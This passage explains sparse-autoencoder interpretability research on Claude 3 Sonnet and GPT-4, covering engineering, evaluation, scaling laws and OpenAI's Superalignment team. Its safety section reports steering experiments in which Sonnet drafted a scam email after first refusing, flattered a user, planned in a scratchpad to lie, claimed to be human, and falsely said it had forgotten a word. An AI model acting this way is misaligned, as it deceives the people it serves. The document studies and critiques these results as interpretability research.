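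Anthropic originally ran the whole process as one job. In the first pass of the later version, each job handles one slice of the text and one group of latents. For each latent, the job keeps a fixed number of the tokens in its slice that activate the latent most strongly, and ten times as many random tokens on which the latent is active. A second pass, split only by latents, merges these lists. This loses none of a latent's strongest tokens, because any token among the strongest in the whole dataset is also among the strongest in its slice.

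The third task, finding how strongly the latent responds to the neighbouring tokens, caused more trouble. The team first divided it by latents, so each job had to load Sonnet's activations around its own examples, which were scattered at random through the dataset. A job that handles 10,000 latents with 200 examples each needs two million examples, on average one in every 50 tokens. Almost every block of the file contains something the job needs, so each job ends up reading nearly the whole file.

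The first shuffle had the same problem, and the solution was similar. The team added a pass divided by dataset, in which each job reads its own slice of the activations once and copies what each group of latents needs into a separate file for that group. In the final pass, divided by latents, a job opens only the files for its group, computes the latent's values on the surrounding tokens and writes them in the form the browser displays.

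The size of the text sample limits what the browser can show. A latent that activates on one token in ten million would have only about ten examples in 100 million tokens, which leaves little basis for describing it.

### Build quickly, rebuild after success

Anthropic deliberately took a shortcut with the first shuffle, though it could have used a well-known technique to build one that scaled to petabytes from the start. Because many research ideas fail, the team generally doesn't invest heavily in the infrastructure for an idea until it sees success. Researchers and engineers often swap roles, so the person who wants a larger experiment may well be the one who rebuilds the code for it.

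The team's own record gives the rule some support, since heavily engineered tools for two of its efforts would soon have gone unused. Before turning to language models, the team tried dictionary learning on small networks that classify handwritten digits, found the problem harder than expected, and moved on. It also recommended ghost grads in January 2024 and had abandoned them by April.

The shortcut in the shuffle saved engineering time while nobody knew whether SAEs would work. Judging by the table above, it probably also caused little delay at first. At 1 TB the first scheme reads five times as much data as the new one, which a cluster can handle, but the ratio rises to 50 at 10 TB and over 300 at 100 TB. If each job reads one gigabyte per second, an assumed rate, then at 100 TB reading takes about 28 hours in the first scheme and less than two minutes per pass in the new one. This is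 consistent with Anthropic's account that shuffling took hours at first and days later.

Every new dataset had to be shuffled before experiments could use it, and Strad reports from the video discussion that this increasingly limited how fast experiments ran, until a redesign made sense. Anthropic hasn't published how many shuffles the team ran or how long either version took to write, so outsiders can't tell whether the shortcut saved more time than it lost. The team probably kept it too long, because quadratic growth is predictable and the slowdown was already severe by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

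The old shuffle was at least easy to replace. Jonathan Marcus built the new one with help from Tom Conerly, starting from a public blog post, and because the training code needs only shuffled data, the shuffling method could change without affecting anything else. The rule is riskier for choices that later work builds on, such as the format of the stored activations or the design of the SAE. Changing either means retraining dictionaries, and researchers may then have to label and study the new latents from the beginning.

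## May 2024: what 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet showed

Bricken and colleagues had left open whether dictionary learning would work on a model that people use. To find out, Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in production, which had been fine-tuned as an assistant. They trained three dictionaries, the largest with 34 million latents, on activations from its middle layer.

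Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The researchers did not report how much worse Sonnet predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations, so outsiders can't tell how much the unexplained variance matters to the model's behaviour. Most latents in the largest dictionary were dead, so "34 million" is the dictionary's size, not the number of concepts found in Sonnet.

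### What a latent responds to

Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic latent by counting Arabic characters, but that method doesn't work for an idea like "tourist attractions". Templeton and colleagues instead gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, a description of a latent and samples of text that activated it. Opus scored each sample from 0, if the description had nothing to do with the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the activating words. The researchers did this with about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure.

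Opus rated text that strongly activated the latents as highly consistent with their descriptions, but the scores fell as activation weakened. The bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. A weak activation might reflect uncertainty in Sonnet, text that is only loosely related, or an SAE that has separated the concepts badly. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, but they were not very worried, because strong activations affect the model most.

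Templeton and colleagues had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, so they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. They reused the automated prediction test from *Towards Monosemanticity*, with Opus in place of Claude 2, and the latents again scored significantly higher on average. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. However, latents from a scrambled model had also done well on the prediction test in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues report no such control for Sonnet. Their comparison shows that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but it is weaker evidence that each latent reflects something Sonnet learned.

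All of these tests measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. The researchers had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale, meaning whether the latent activates when the concept is present, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased text about a concept. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

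The bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Some latents respond to almost any picture, so the researchers excluded those that were active on an image of Taylor Swift. The bridge latent then ranked first for an image of the bridge. The researchers chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the results show that latents can carry over from text to images but not how often this happens.

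A latent for errors in code took more work to interpret. It was active on a Python function that misspelled "right" as "rihgt", and on the same bug in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. Division by zero and invalid inputs also activated it. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of programming errors, though probably not all of them.

### Changing a latent and watching the output

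Templeton and colleagues steered Sonnet to test whether latents affect what it writes. At every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over. They set one latent to a chosen value, recomputed the reconstruction, added the original error back and ran the remaining layers. They expressed each value as a multiple of the latent's highest activation in the training data. A negative multiple subtracts the latent's direction, which never happens in normal use.

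Steering usually had an interesting effect only when the researchers set a latent outside its normal range, and they mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The researchers suspect they needed values outside the normal range because related latents normally activate together and they were changing only one.

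Setting the code error latent to three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program. Setting it to −5 times its maximum made Sonnet give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. Another latent responds to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. With this latent at five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 when asked to run a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returned a sum.

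These results are good evidence that some latents have causal effects. The researchers inferred each latent's meaning only from text that activated it, and that meaning predicted the effect of forcing the latent on elsewhere. But they chose which examples to present and did not report what share of latents steer Sonnet as their descriptions suggest. Forcing a latent to a large value also reveals little about what it does at ordinary strength.

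The researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in Sonnet's next-token prediction. On the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the five latents that did most to make Sonnet predict "Sacramento" rather than "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. On a similar question about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California latent had little effect, which is what one would expect if Sonnet used it only to find the state.

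A search limited to the most active latents would have missed some of these, since the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation and the California latent 97th. Across this prompt and another, a latent's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of removing it. Attribution, an estimate that takes less computation, multiplies a latent's activation by the gradient of the output along its direction, and it had a correlation of about 0.8 with that effect. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the method mostly found latents for the input text or the answer, and no intermediate steps.

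The best-known steering result came from the bridge latent. With the latent set to ten times its maximum, Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Later that week Anthropic put a version steered this way on its public website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

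Anthropic pointed out that it had not instructed the model to act like a bridge or retrained it on new data, and described the intervention as "precise, surgical". The researchers changed only one latent, but the effect on Sonnet's answers was much less precise, because the bridge came up in replies to unrelated questions. The demo vividly illustrated a causal effect, but it was not evidence that steering can correct one behaviour without changing others.

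### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues then searched for latents related to ways a language model might do harm. They usually gave Sonnet a few prompts about a topic, noted which latents were active, and excluded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. They found latents for biological weapons, security flaws in code, racist slurs, manipulation, and hiding one's strength until the right moment. The table lists some of the steering experiments.

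| Latent | Multiple of its maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a buffer overflow |
| Scam emails | 10 | Drafted an email asking for $1,000,000, after refusing without steering |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2 | Said that it was a person |

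The researchers repeatedly warned against reading too much into these results, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They were not surprised that such latents exist, since Sonnet's training text must have included many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. When they set a hate-related latent to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself. They found this unnerving but noted that it does not mean Sonnet would say such things in normal use, where users cannot set latents so high.

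The same caution applies to latents that were active when a person asked Sonnet about itself, including ones for ghosts, entrapment, and artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Sonnet might use a latent about dangerous AI just to explain that Anthropic trained it to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of the latents could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work did not show that any were.

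In a case study of deception, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet said it had, though a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty had the same effect.

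This is far from a lie detector. The researchers used one prompt that they already knew would produce a false answer, and the latent they noticed also responds to dilemmas that involve no lying, including fictional characters' dilemmas. They did not measure how often it is active during honest answers or inactive during false ones. Evaluating a detector requires both figures, and the second concerns sensitivity, which they had struggled to measure even for simple concepts.

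The researchers also compared steering with latents to a simpler method that needs no dictionary. For seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked, they took Sonnet's average activation on one or two examples of the concept and subtracted its average activation on contrasting examples. Steering with the resulting direction worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. This comparison favours the latents because they chose only cases where latents had already succeeded. They acknowledged that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples, and later tests against linear probes examined this properly.

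Regardless of how such comparisons turn out, a dictionary has the advantage that it may turn up concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, the researchers probably would not have built a probe for internal conflict to study a lie about forgetting. One dictionary also yields millions of directions at once, whereas a probe may need its own dataset for each concept.

### Which concepts get their own latent

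Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept's feature, they gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then explained each feature based on text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations treated the concept as the most important part.

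The researchers applied this to between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. How often a concept appeared in the training data largely predicted whether it had a latent. Elements mentioned often almost always had one, while those mentioned rarely did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The live counts in the table are calculated from the published shares of dead latents.

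| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for about an even chance | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | Just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | Just under 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | Just under 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 11 |

When the researchers divided out the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly overlapped. This result can help with planning because it shows roughly how large a dictionary must be before a concept of known rarity gets its own latent. It also makes dead latents a bigger problem than they first appear, because only live ones help a dictionary cover rarer concepts.

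The last column shows that some of a larger dictionary's extra latents divide concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, which is the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen. Others represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents that appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

The researchers measured a concept's frequency by searching for its name as a separate word, which overcounts elements such as lead, whose names have other meanings. They also could not tell whether a missing latent meant that the concept was too rare in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two closely resembled each other. The dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. But such a combination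 is much harder to find than a single latent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a rare and dangerous topic.

### What a full dictionary would take

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and no way to know when they had found them all, but they thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They expected to need about a billion live latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, some 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had. They also reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times data, so a dictionary with a billion live latents would take roughly 7,000 times the compute of their largest, if the same share of latents died.

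That calculation covers only one point in the model. The researchers wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet, and that the field would have to find far more efficient algorithms. They suggested reducing the compute needed for each latent, perhaps with a mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of a network on each input), or learning rare features from less data. Anthropic has not published the compute used for Sonnet or for its SAEs, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

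Better algorithms would not solve every problem. Templeton and colleagues had no ground truth for checking whether latents with a low training loss reflected Sonnet's computation. When they tried a sparsity penalty meant to reduce shrinkage, their proxy measures improved but the latents became harder to interpret, and they could not explain why. They also expected that Sonnet stores some features partly in later layers, which an SAE trained on a middle layer would miss.

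### The announcement and the press

Anthropic was more confident in its announcement. Because steering changed Sonnet's behaviour as expected, the company wrote, the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. That is reasonable for the latents the researchers steered, but those were a tiny sample of the millions in the dictionaries. Steering also adds the SAE's error back into the activation, so it cannot show that the reconstruction as a whole is faithful. The company also acknowledged that a full dictionary would be "cost-prohibitive", and that it still had to find the circuits that use the features and show that the safety-related ones could improve safety.

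Some press accounts went further. VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* that Anthropic had compared the millions of features it found with the "billions" in the largest models, although Templeton and colleagues had declined to estimate a total. VentureBeat also wrote that the team was uncovering "pathways" in the model's brain. But an SAE on one layer finds what is represented there, and the Bryant experiment tested only which of those latents affected the answer, not how they influenced one another.

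GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* reported that Anthropic's post disclosed 10 million features, but the post gives the number only as "millions". The article also described hope that AI companies would "soon have much more control" over their models, citing Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT. In the quotation, Andreas says that understanding models will help people build better tools for controlling them, but he doesn't say when.

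Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) was more careful. It reported that the work was expensive, that there was no estimate of how many features there are, and that researchers might have to catalogue each model separately. It still concluded that generative AI was becoming "easier to directly program", which might make its guardrails more reliable. But Templeton and colleagues had to find a suitable strength for each latent by trial and error, and they had not rigorously compared their method with other ways of steering a model.

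## June 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and the end of Superalignment

On June 6, 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic published its Sonnet dictionaries, OpenAI published results from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using residual stream activations from five sixths of the way through the model. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it served only to predict the next token. They ran most of their comparisons on GPT-2 small, an open 2019 model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. OpenAI had already disbanded the team that produced the work.

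### Setting the number of active latents directly

Anthropic's researchers found out only after training how many latents a given penalty λ left active. OpenAI used a design that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, the k-sparse autoencoder, which co-author Gabriel Goh suggested for the project. In the notation of the first section:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Df + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder scores every latent against the activation. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents at k for every token, so the loss is just the squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

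With k = 2 and the scores from the worked example in the first section, TopK would keep the same two latents, 1 and 5. Training would settle on the values that fit best, 3 and 2, instead of 2.97 and 1.97, because nothing rewards smaller values.

On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than the plain ReLU design at the same sparsity and was about level with Gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU grew with the number of latents. To see how much of that lead came from shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty pushes activation values down, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active on each token and searched for the values that minimized the error. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, which is consistent with shrinkage, but did not shift up or down on average in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain TopK's advantage.

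A TopK SAE uses exactly k latents for every token, whether the text is simple or complicated, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal. It also adapts to the k it was trained with. Keeping somewhat more than k latents after training reduces the reconstruction error slightly, but keeping many more makes it much worse. Adding a second, lightly weighted loss at 4k during training fixes this but slightly raises the error at k.

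### Keeping latents alive

Dead latents had taken up about two thirds of Anthropic's largest dictionary. OpenAI's researchers used two remedies.

In the simpler one, tied initialization, Gao and his co-authors started each latent's encoder and decoder weights in the same direction and then let training change them separately. A latent that starts this way responds to activations that already contain the direction it writes, so switching it on tends to improve the reconstruction from the start of training. Anthropic's team independently arrived at the same initialization in April 2024.

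The other remedy is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles Anthropic's ghost grads. During training, the program flags any latent that has not activated for some 10 million tokens. It then takes the reconstruction error that the active latents leave, e = x − x̂, and uses the highest-scoring flagged latents, typically 512 of them, to build an estimate ê of that error. The full loss becomes

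L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents get a training signal again because they now have a job, which is to explain what the others missed. AuxK added only about 10% to the compute, far less than ghost grads, because it reuses the scores that the encoder has already calculated. At the largest sizes the term very occasionally produced an invalid number, and the team set it to zero whenever that happened so that the run would not collapse.

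Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents were dead in an experiment on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents. With both remedies, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. Because the models and SAE sizes differ, the gap between these figures is only a rough measure of what the remedies achieved. The comparison with Anthropic is also loose. By the same definition of a dead latent, OpenAI's SAE had about 15.6 million live latents, while Anthropic's, which was twice as wide, had 11.7 million. The plain ReLU design does not fully explain Anthropic's dead latents, since OpenAI's own ReLU baselines also had few when the team reset them periodically.

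AuxK keeps latents active but does not necessarily make them useful, and it also acts on latents that are rare for a good reason. A latent for a concept found once in 100 million tokens will be flagged as dead most of the time, and the auxiliary loss will keep pulling it towards the remaining reconstruction error. Gao's team noted that one activation in 10 million tokens is therefore "in some sense the minimum density", although the small weight on the loss may let some rarer latents survive. Templeton and colleagues had wanted dictionaries that reach concepts a hundred times rarer than this minimum.

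### How the error falls with size

To plan their runs on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget. Gao and colleagues tried the same approach and found the expected power law, but they considered it "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Developers of language models care about predictions, so a lower loss is what they want. Researchers who train an SAE want the latents, and a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily simply because it has more latents to choose from. The team therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results on GPT-4. For n latents in total and k active, the normalized error is

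L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The normalized error is the fraction of variance unexplained. The left-hand term falls as n, the number of latents in the dictionary, grows. The right-hand term does not contain n, so adding latents cannot bring the error below it.

At k = 32, ln k is about 3.47. The left-hand term reduces to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163), and the floor to exp(−1.61), or 0.20. The formula then gives these errors:

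| Latents | Part that falls with size | Floor | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The largest of these has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and removes a little over half of the reducible error. Extrapolated to a billion latents, far beyond the data, the formula gives an error of 0.25. Allowing more active latents (a higher k) lowers both the reducible error and the floor. With 16.8 million latents and k = 128, the error is 0.23 and the floor is 0.18. The formula fails when k approaches the length of the activation vector, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

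The floor surprised the team, because an SAE with unlimited latents should in principle have none. Alec Radford, a co-author, suggested adding the term, and it improved the fit substantially. The team proposed that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. In a test on 768 random numbers per token, the error fell only as n to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. A component that shrinks so slowly would look like a floor over any range of sizes that is practical to test. If the explanation is right, part of what a dictionary misses is not made of features. But a good fit cannot establish this, and the researchers say they do not fully understand the term.

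The amount of training data poses another problem for extrapolation. On GPT-4, OpenAI found that the number of training tokens needed grew as the 0.65 power of the number of latents, so a dictionary 60 times as wide would train on only about a quarter as many tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must break eventually, since the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero. Templeton and colleagues had assumed that tokens would grow in proportion to latents, so the two views differ only on how soon the slower growth ends.

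The team stopped the largest run before convergence because of compute constraints and left it out of the series used for the law, so it does not test the formula. The 0.30 in the table is a prediction for a fully trained SAE of that size with k = 32, not a measurement of the one OpenAI built.

### Splitting the work across 512 pieces

The 512 pieces of OpenAI's largest SAE hold 32,768 latents each, if they are equal. This division makes TopK harder to compute, because the k highest scores for a token may lie in any of the pieces. The chips therefore have to exchange candidates on every step to determine which ones qualify. To limit the traffic, the team capped the number of candidates each piece could send, using a capacity factor of 2, which presumably means twice an even share.

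Large batches require fewer such exchanges per token. OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, at least 32 times as many as Anthropic. At that size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps. Changing the batch size substantially affected the best error for a fixed compute budget, but it hardly affected the error at convergence if the researchers adjusted the other settings to match.

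The team also avoided arithmetic on zeros. At k = 32, a token uses only 32 of the 16.8 million decoder columns, and the others add nothing to the reconstruction or to most of the training calculation. Leo Gao wrote GPU routines that skip them. One multiplies a full matrix by a matrix that is almost entirely zeros, and another multiplies two full matrices but computes only the entries at positions chosen in advance. Together with a shortcut for the bias b, these routines cover five of the six large operations in a training step.

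The sixth is the encoder's scoring pass, which compares every token with every latent to find the highest scores. If the other five took no time, a step would need a sixth of the original computation, so the theoretical gain is up to six times. In practice, the scoring pass took much of the compute, and storing the scores took much of the memory. A batch of 131,072 tokens yields 2.2 trillion scores, and at k = 32 TopK discards all but about 4 million of them. Further gains would require an encoder that does not score every latent, which is why OpenAI, like Anthropic, was interested in mixtures of experts.

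### Two fidelity figures for one dictionary

Replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by the older measure. The researchers preferred to measure the damage in training compute, and by that measure GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The older measure compares the SAE with deletion:

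fraction recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that 1.8% of that increase can still be serious. A modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's normal loss is 2.0 and rises to 12.0 when its residual stream is set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of that gap leaves a loss of 2.18. If ten times the compute lowers the loss of such models by about 8%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of about 2.18. The 98.2% recovery and the tenfold reduction in compute therefore describe the same 0.18 rise in loss.

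Percentages of recovered loss also depend heavily on what the researchers delete. The widest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* recovered 94.5%, but relative to deleting one MLP layer, which should do much less harm than deleting the whole residual stream. The higher figure for GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that its dictionary is better. Templeton and colleagues published neither kind of figure for Sonnet, so the two laboratories' largest dictionaries cannot be compared on this point.

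The compute measure is the more informative of the two because it indicates how useful the dictionary is. Researchers who studied GPT-4 only through this dictionary would be studying a much weaker model. Outsiders cannot reproduce the measure because they lack OpenAI's curve of loss against compute for models in GPT-4's family. It is also an average, so it does not show which abilities GPT-4 loses when the SAE is inserted, and these might differ from the abilities missing in a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The 10% figure also does not mean that the dictionary explains 10% of the model.

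Squared error alone would have missed some of the harm that reconstructions do to a model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a text is unusually large and easy to reconstruct by that measure, yet replacing it with its reconstruction hurts predictions more than doing the same at other positions.

### What the latents were like

Gao and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the latents separately from the quality of the reconstruction. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a text is in French or whether the person it describes is a journalist. For each task they fitted a simple classifier to one latent at a time and kept the best result, so a dictionary scores well if some latent matches each property. On GPT-4 the scores improved throughout training, although the SAE was given no labels. In the largest SAE, latents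 for these properties began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, more than Anthropic had used to train any dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The test takes little compute, but it relies on the researchers' guesses about which features a model ought to have, and they found it noisy.

The OpenAI team was also wary of explanations that are too broad. In OpenAI's earlier work on automated interpretation, a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" got a high score for an explanation covering every use of "stop". Such an explanation has good recall, because it covers all the text that activates the unit, but poor precision, because it also covers much text that doesn't. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the judge took too much compute, so the team used Neuron to Graph, a less compute-intensive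 method that describes a latent by short patterns of tokens with wildcards. Explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and slightly lower precision. Token patterns cannot capture abstract concepts, so this comparison covers only the simpler part of what a latent might represent.

In a further test on GPT-2 small, OpenAI removed latents one at a time and measured the effective share of possible next tokens this affected, at the current position and later ones. The average was 10–14% for a latent and about 60% for a single number in the residual stream. If a model's computation is sparse, its real components should have narrow effects, as the latents did.

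All these measures generally improved as the total number of latents grew. Increasing k, the number of active latents, made simple explanations less accurate but gave better matches to the 61 tasks and narrower effects on the output. All the trends reversed when k came close to the length of the activation. In that range, the SAEs learned many latents that were active on a large share of tokens and were therefore harder to interpret.

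The evidence was weakest for GPT-4 itself. In GPT-2 small, most latents seemed interpretable to the researchers even on randomly chosen activations. In GPT-4 they found more complex latents, including some for a single concept in several languages and for algebraic rings, but a large share of random activations did not fit one meaning. The SAE also processed only 64 tokens of context at a time, which the team thought might be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the work, OpenAI called the 16 million patterns "oft-interpretable" and acknowledged that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. It also estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

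OpenAI released its code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a browser showing latents from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Other researchers could test the method on GPT-2 small. They could look at GPT-4's latents, as they could at Sonnet's, but could not run them on new text.

### Superalignment and the promise of 20%

The paper's first page credits the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The plan included interpretability from the start, because the team wanted to check a model's training by automating the search for dangerous internals. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over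 the next four years" to the problem.

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed in reply that OpenAI had much more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team and told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company described this as a deeper integration of the work into its research teams and said the process had begun "weeks ago".

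On May 21, the day Anthropic's Sonnet results appeared, Fortune published a more detailed account of the compute dispute, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. The sources said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests for it, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals.

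Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman, whom the company soon rehired. One source disputed this, saying the trouble had existed from the beginning. All the sources were anonymous, some for fear of losing their jobs and others for fear of losing equity. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, and neither did McGrew or Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the sources also linked to the decisions.

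The sources' main claim fits what Leike said under his own name, and nobody at the company denied it to Fortune. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the promise precisely. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the last schedule, a small share in the first ten months would have been consistent with the pledge. The announcement also dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI expected many teams to work on that problem, so compute used elsewhere in the company might have counted.

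The GPT-4 paper came out about three weeks after the team ended. Its nine authors included Leike and Sutskever. The others thanked them for creating the conditions for the work, and thanked David Farhi, a colleague at OpenAI, for supporting it after the two had left. Gao and colleagues do not say what caused the compute constraints on their largest run or mention the dispute, so the unfinished run is not evidence for either side.

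### Interpretability at OpenAI since then

Jeffrey Wu, who had managed the core researchers on the project, left within a few months. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among a series of departures from the company's work on the long-term safety of advanced AI. The article cited an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that about 16 of some 30 people in that area remained. His estimate covers much more than interpretability. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

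Interpretability research continued at OpenAI. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, leads the team, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a program that pairs trainees with AI safety researchers. The profile was online in February 2026 and does not give the date he took over. He was the first author of Transformer Debugger, a 2024 OpenAI interpretability tool whose other authors included Gao, Wu, Tom Dupré la Tour and Henk Tillman, and he had commented on a draft of the GPT-4 paper. Dupré la Tour, one of the paper's core contributors, was still doing interpretability research at OpenAI according to his own MATS profile, which was online in June 2026.

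Two other OpenAI teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI also closed. According to The Next Web, the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months.

In June 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Researcher, Interpretability* on a team within Safety Systems, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. The duties included building infrastructure for studying model internals at scale, so OpenAI still expected its interpretability researchers to be engineers as well. The team also wanted to build models whose representations are easier to understand, as OpenAI had tried to do with the weight-sparse models it published in 2025.

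Mossing's interests have moved away from ever larger dictionaries. He writes that he prefers "simple, practical interpretability approaches" that make models safer, and he proposes projects to trainees on how models represent personas and goals. He suggests finding these representations with either methods like SAEs or simpler ones.

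## June 2024 onward: hiring engineers and dividing the work

On June 13, 2024, three weeks after publishing the Sonnet dictionaries, Anthropic used them to recruit. In a post describing its shuffle and visualization pipeline, it wrote that to continue making progress "we need more engineers". The interpretability team had 18 members, and Anthropic wanted to add at least five senior engineers and two managers, enough to make the team more than a third larger.

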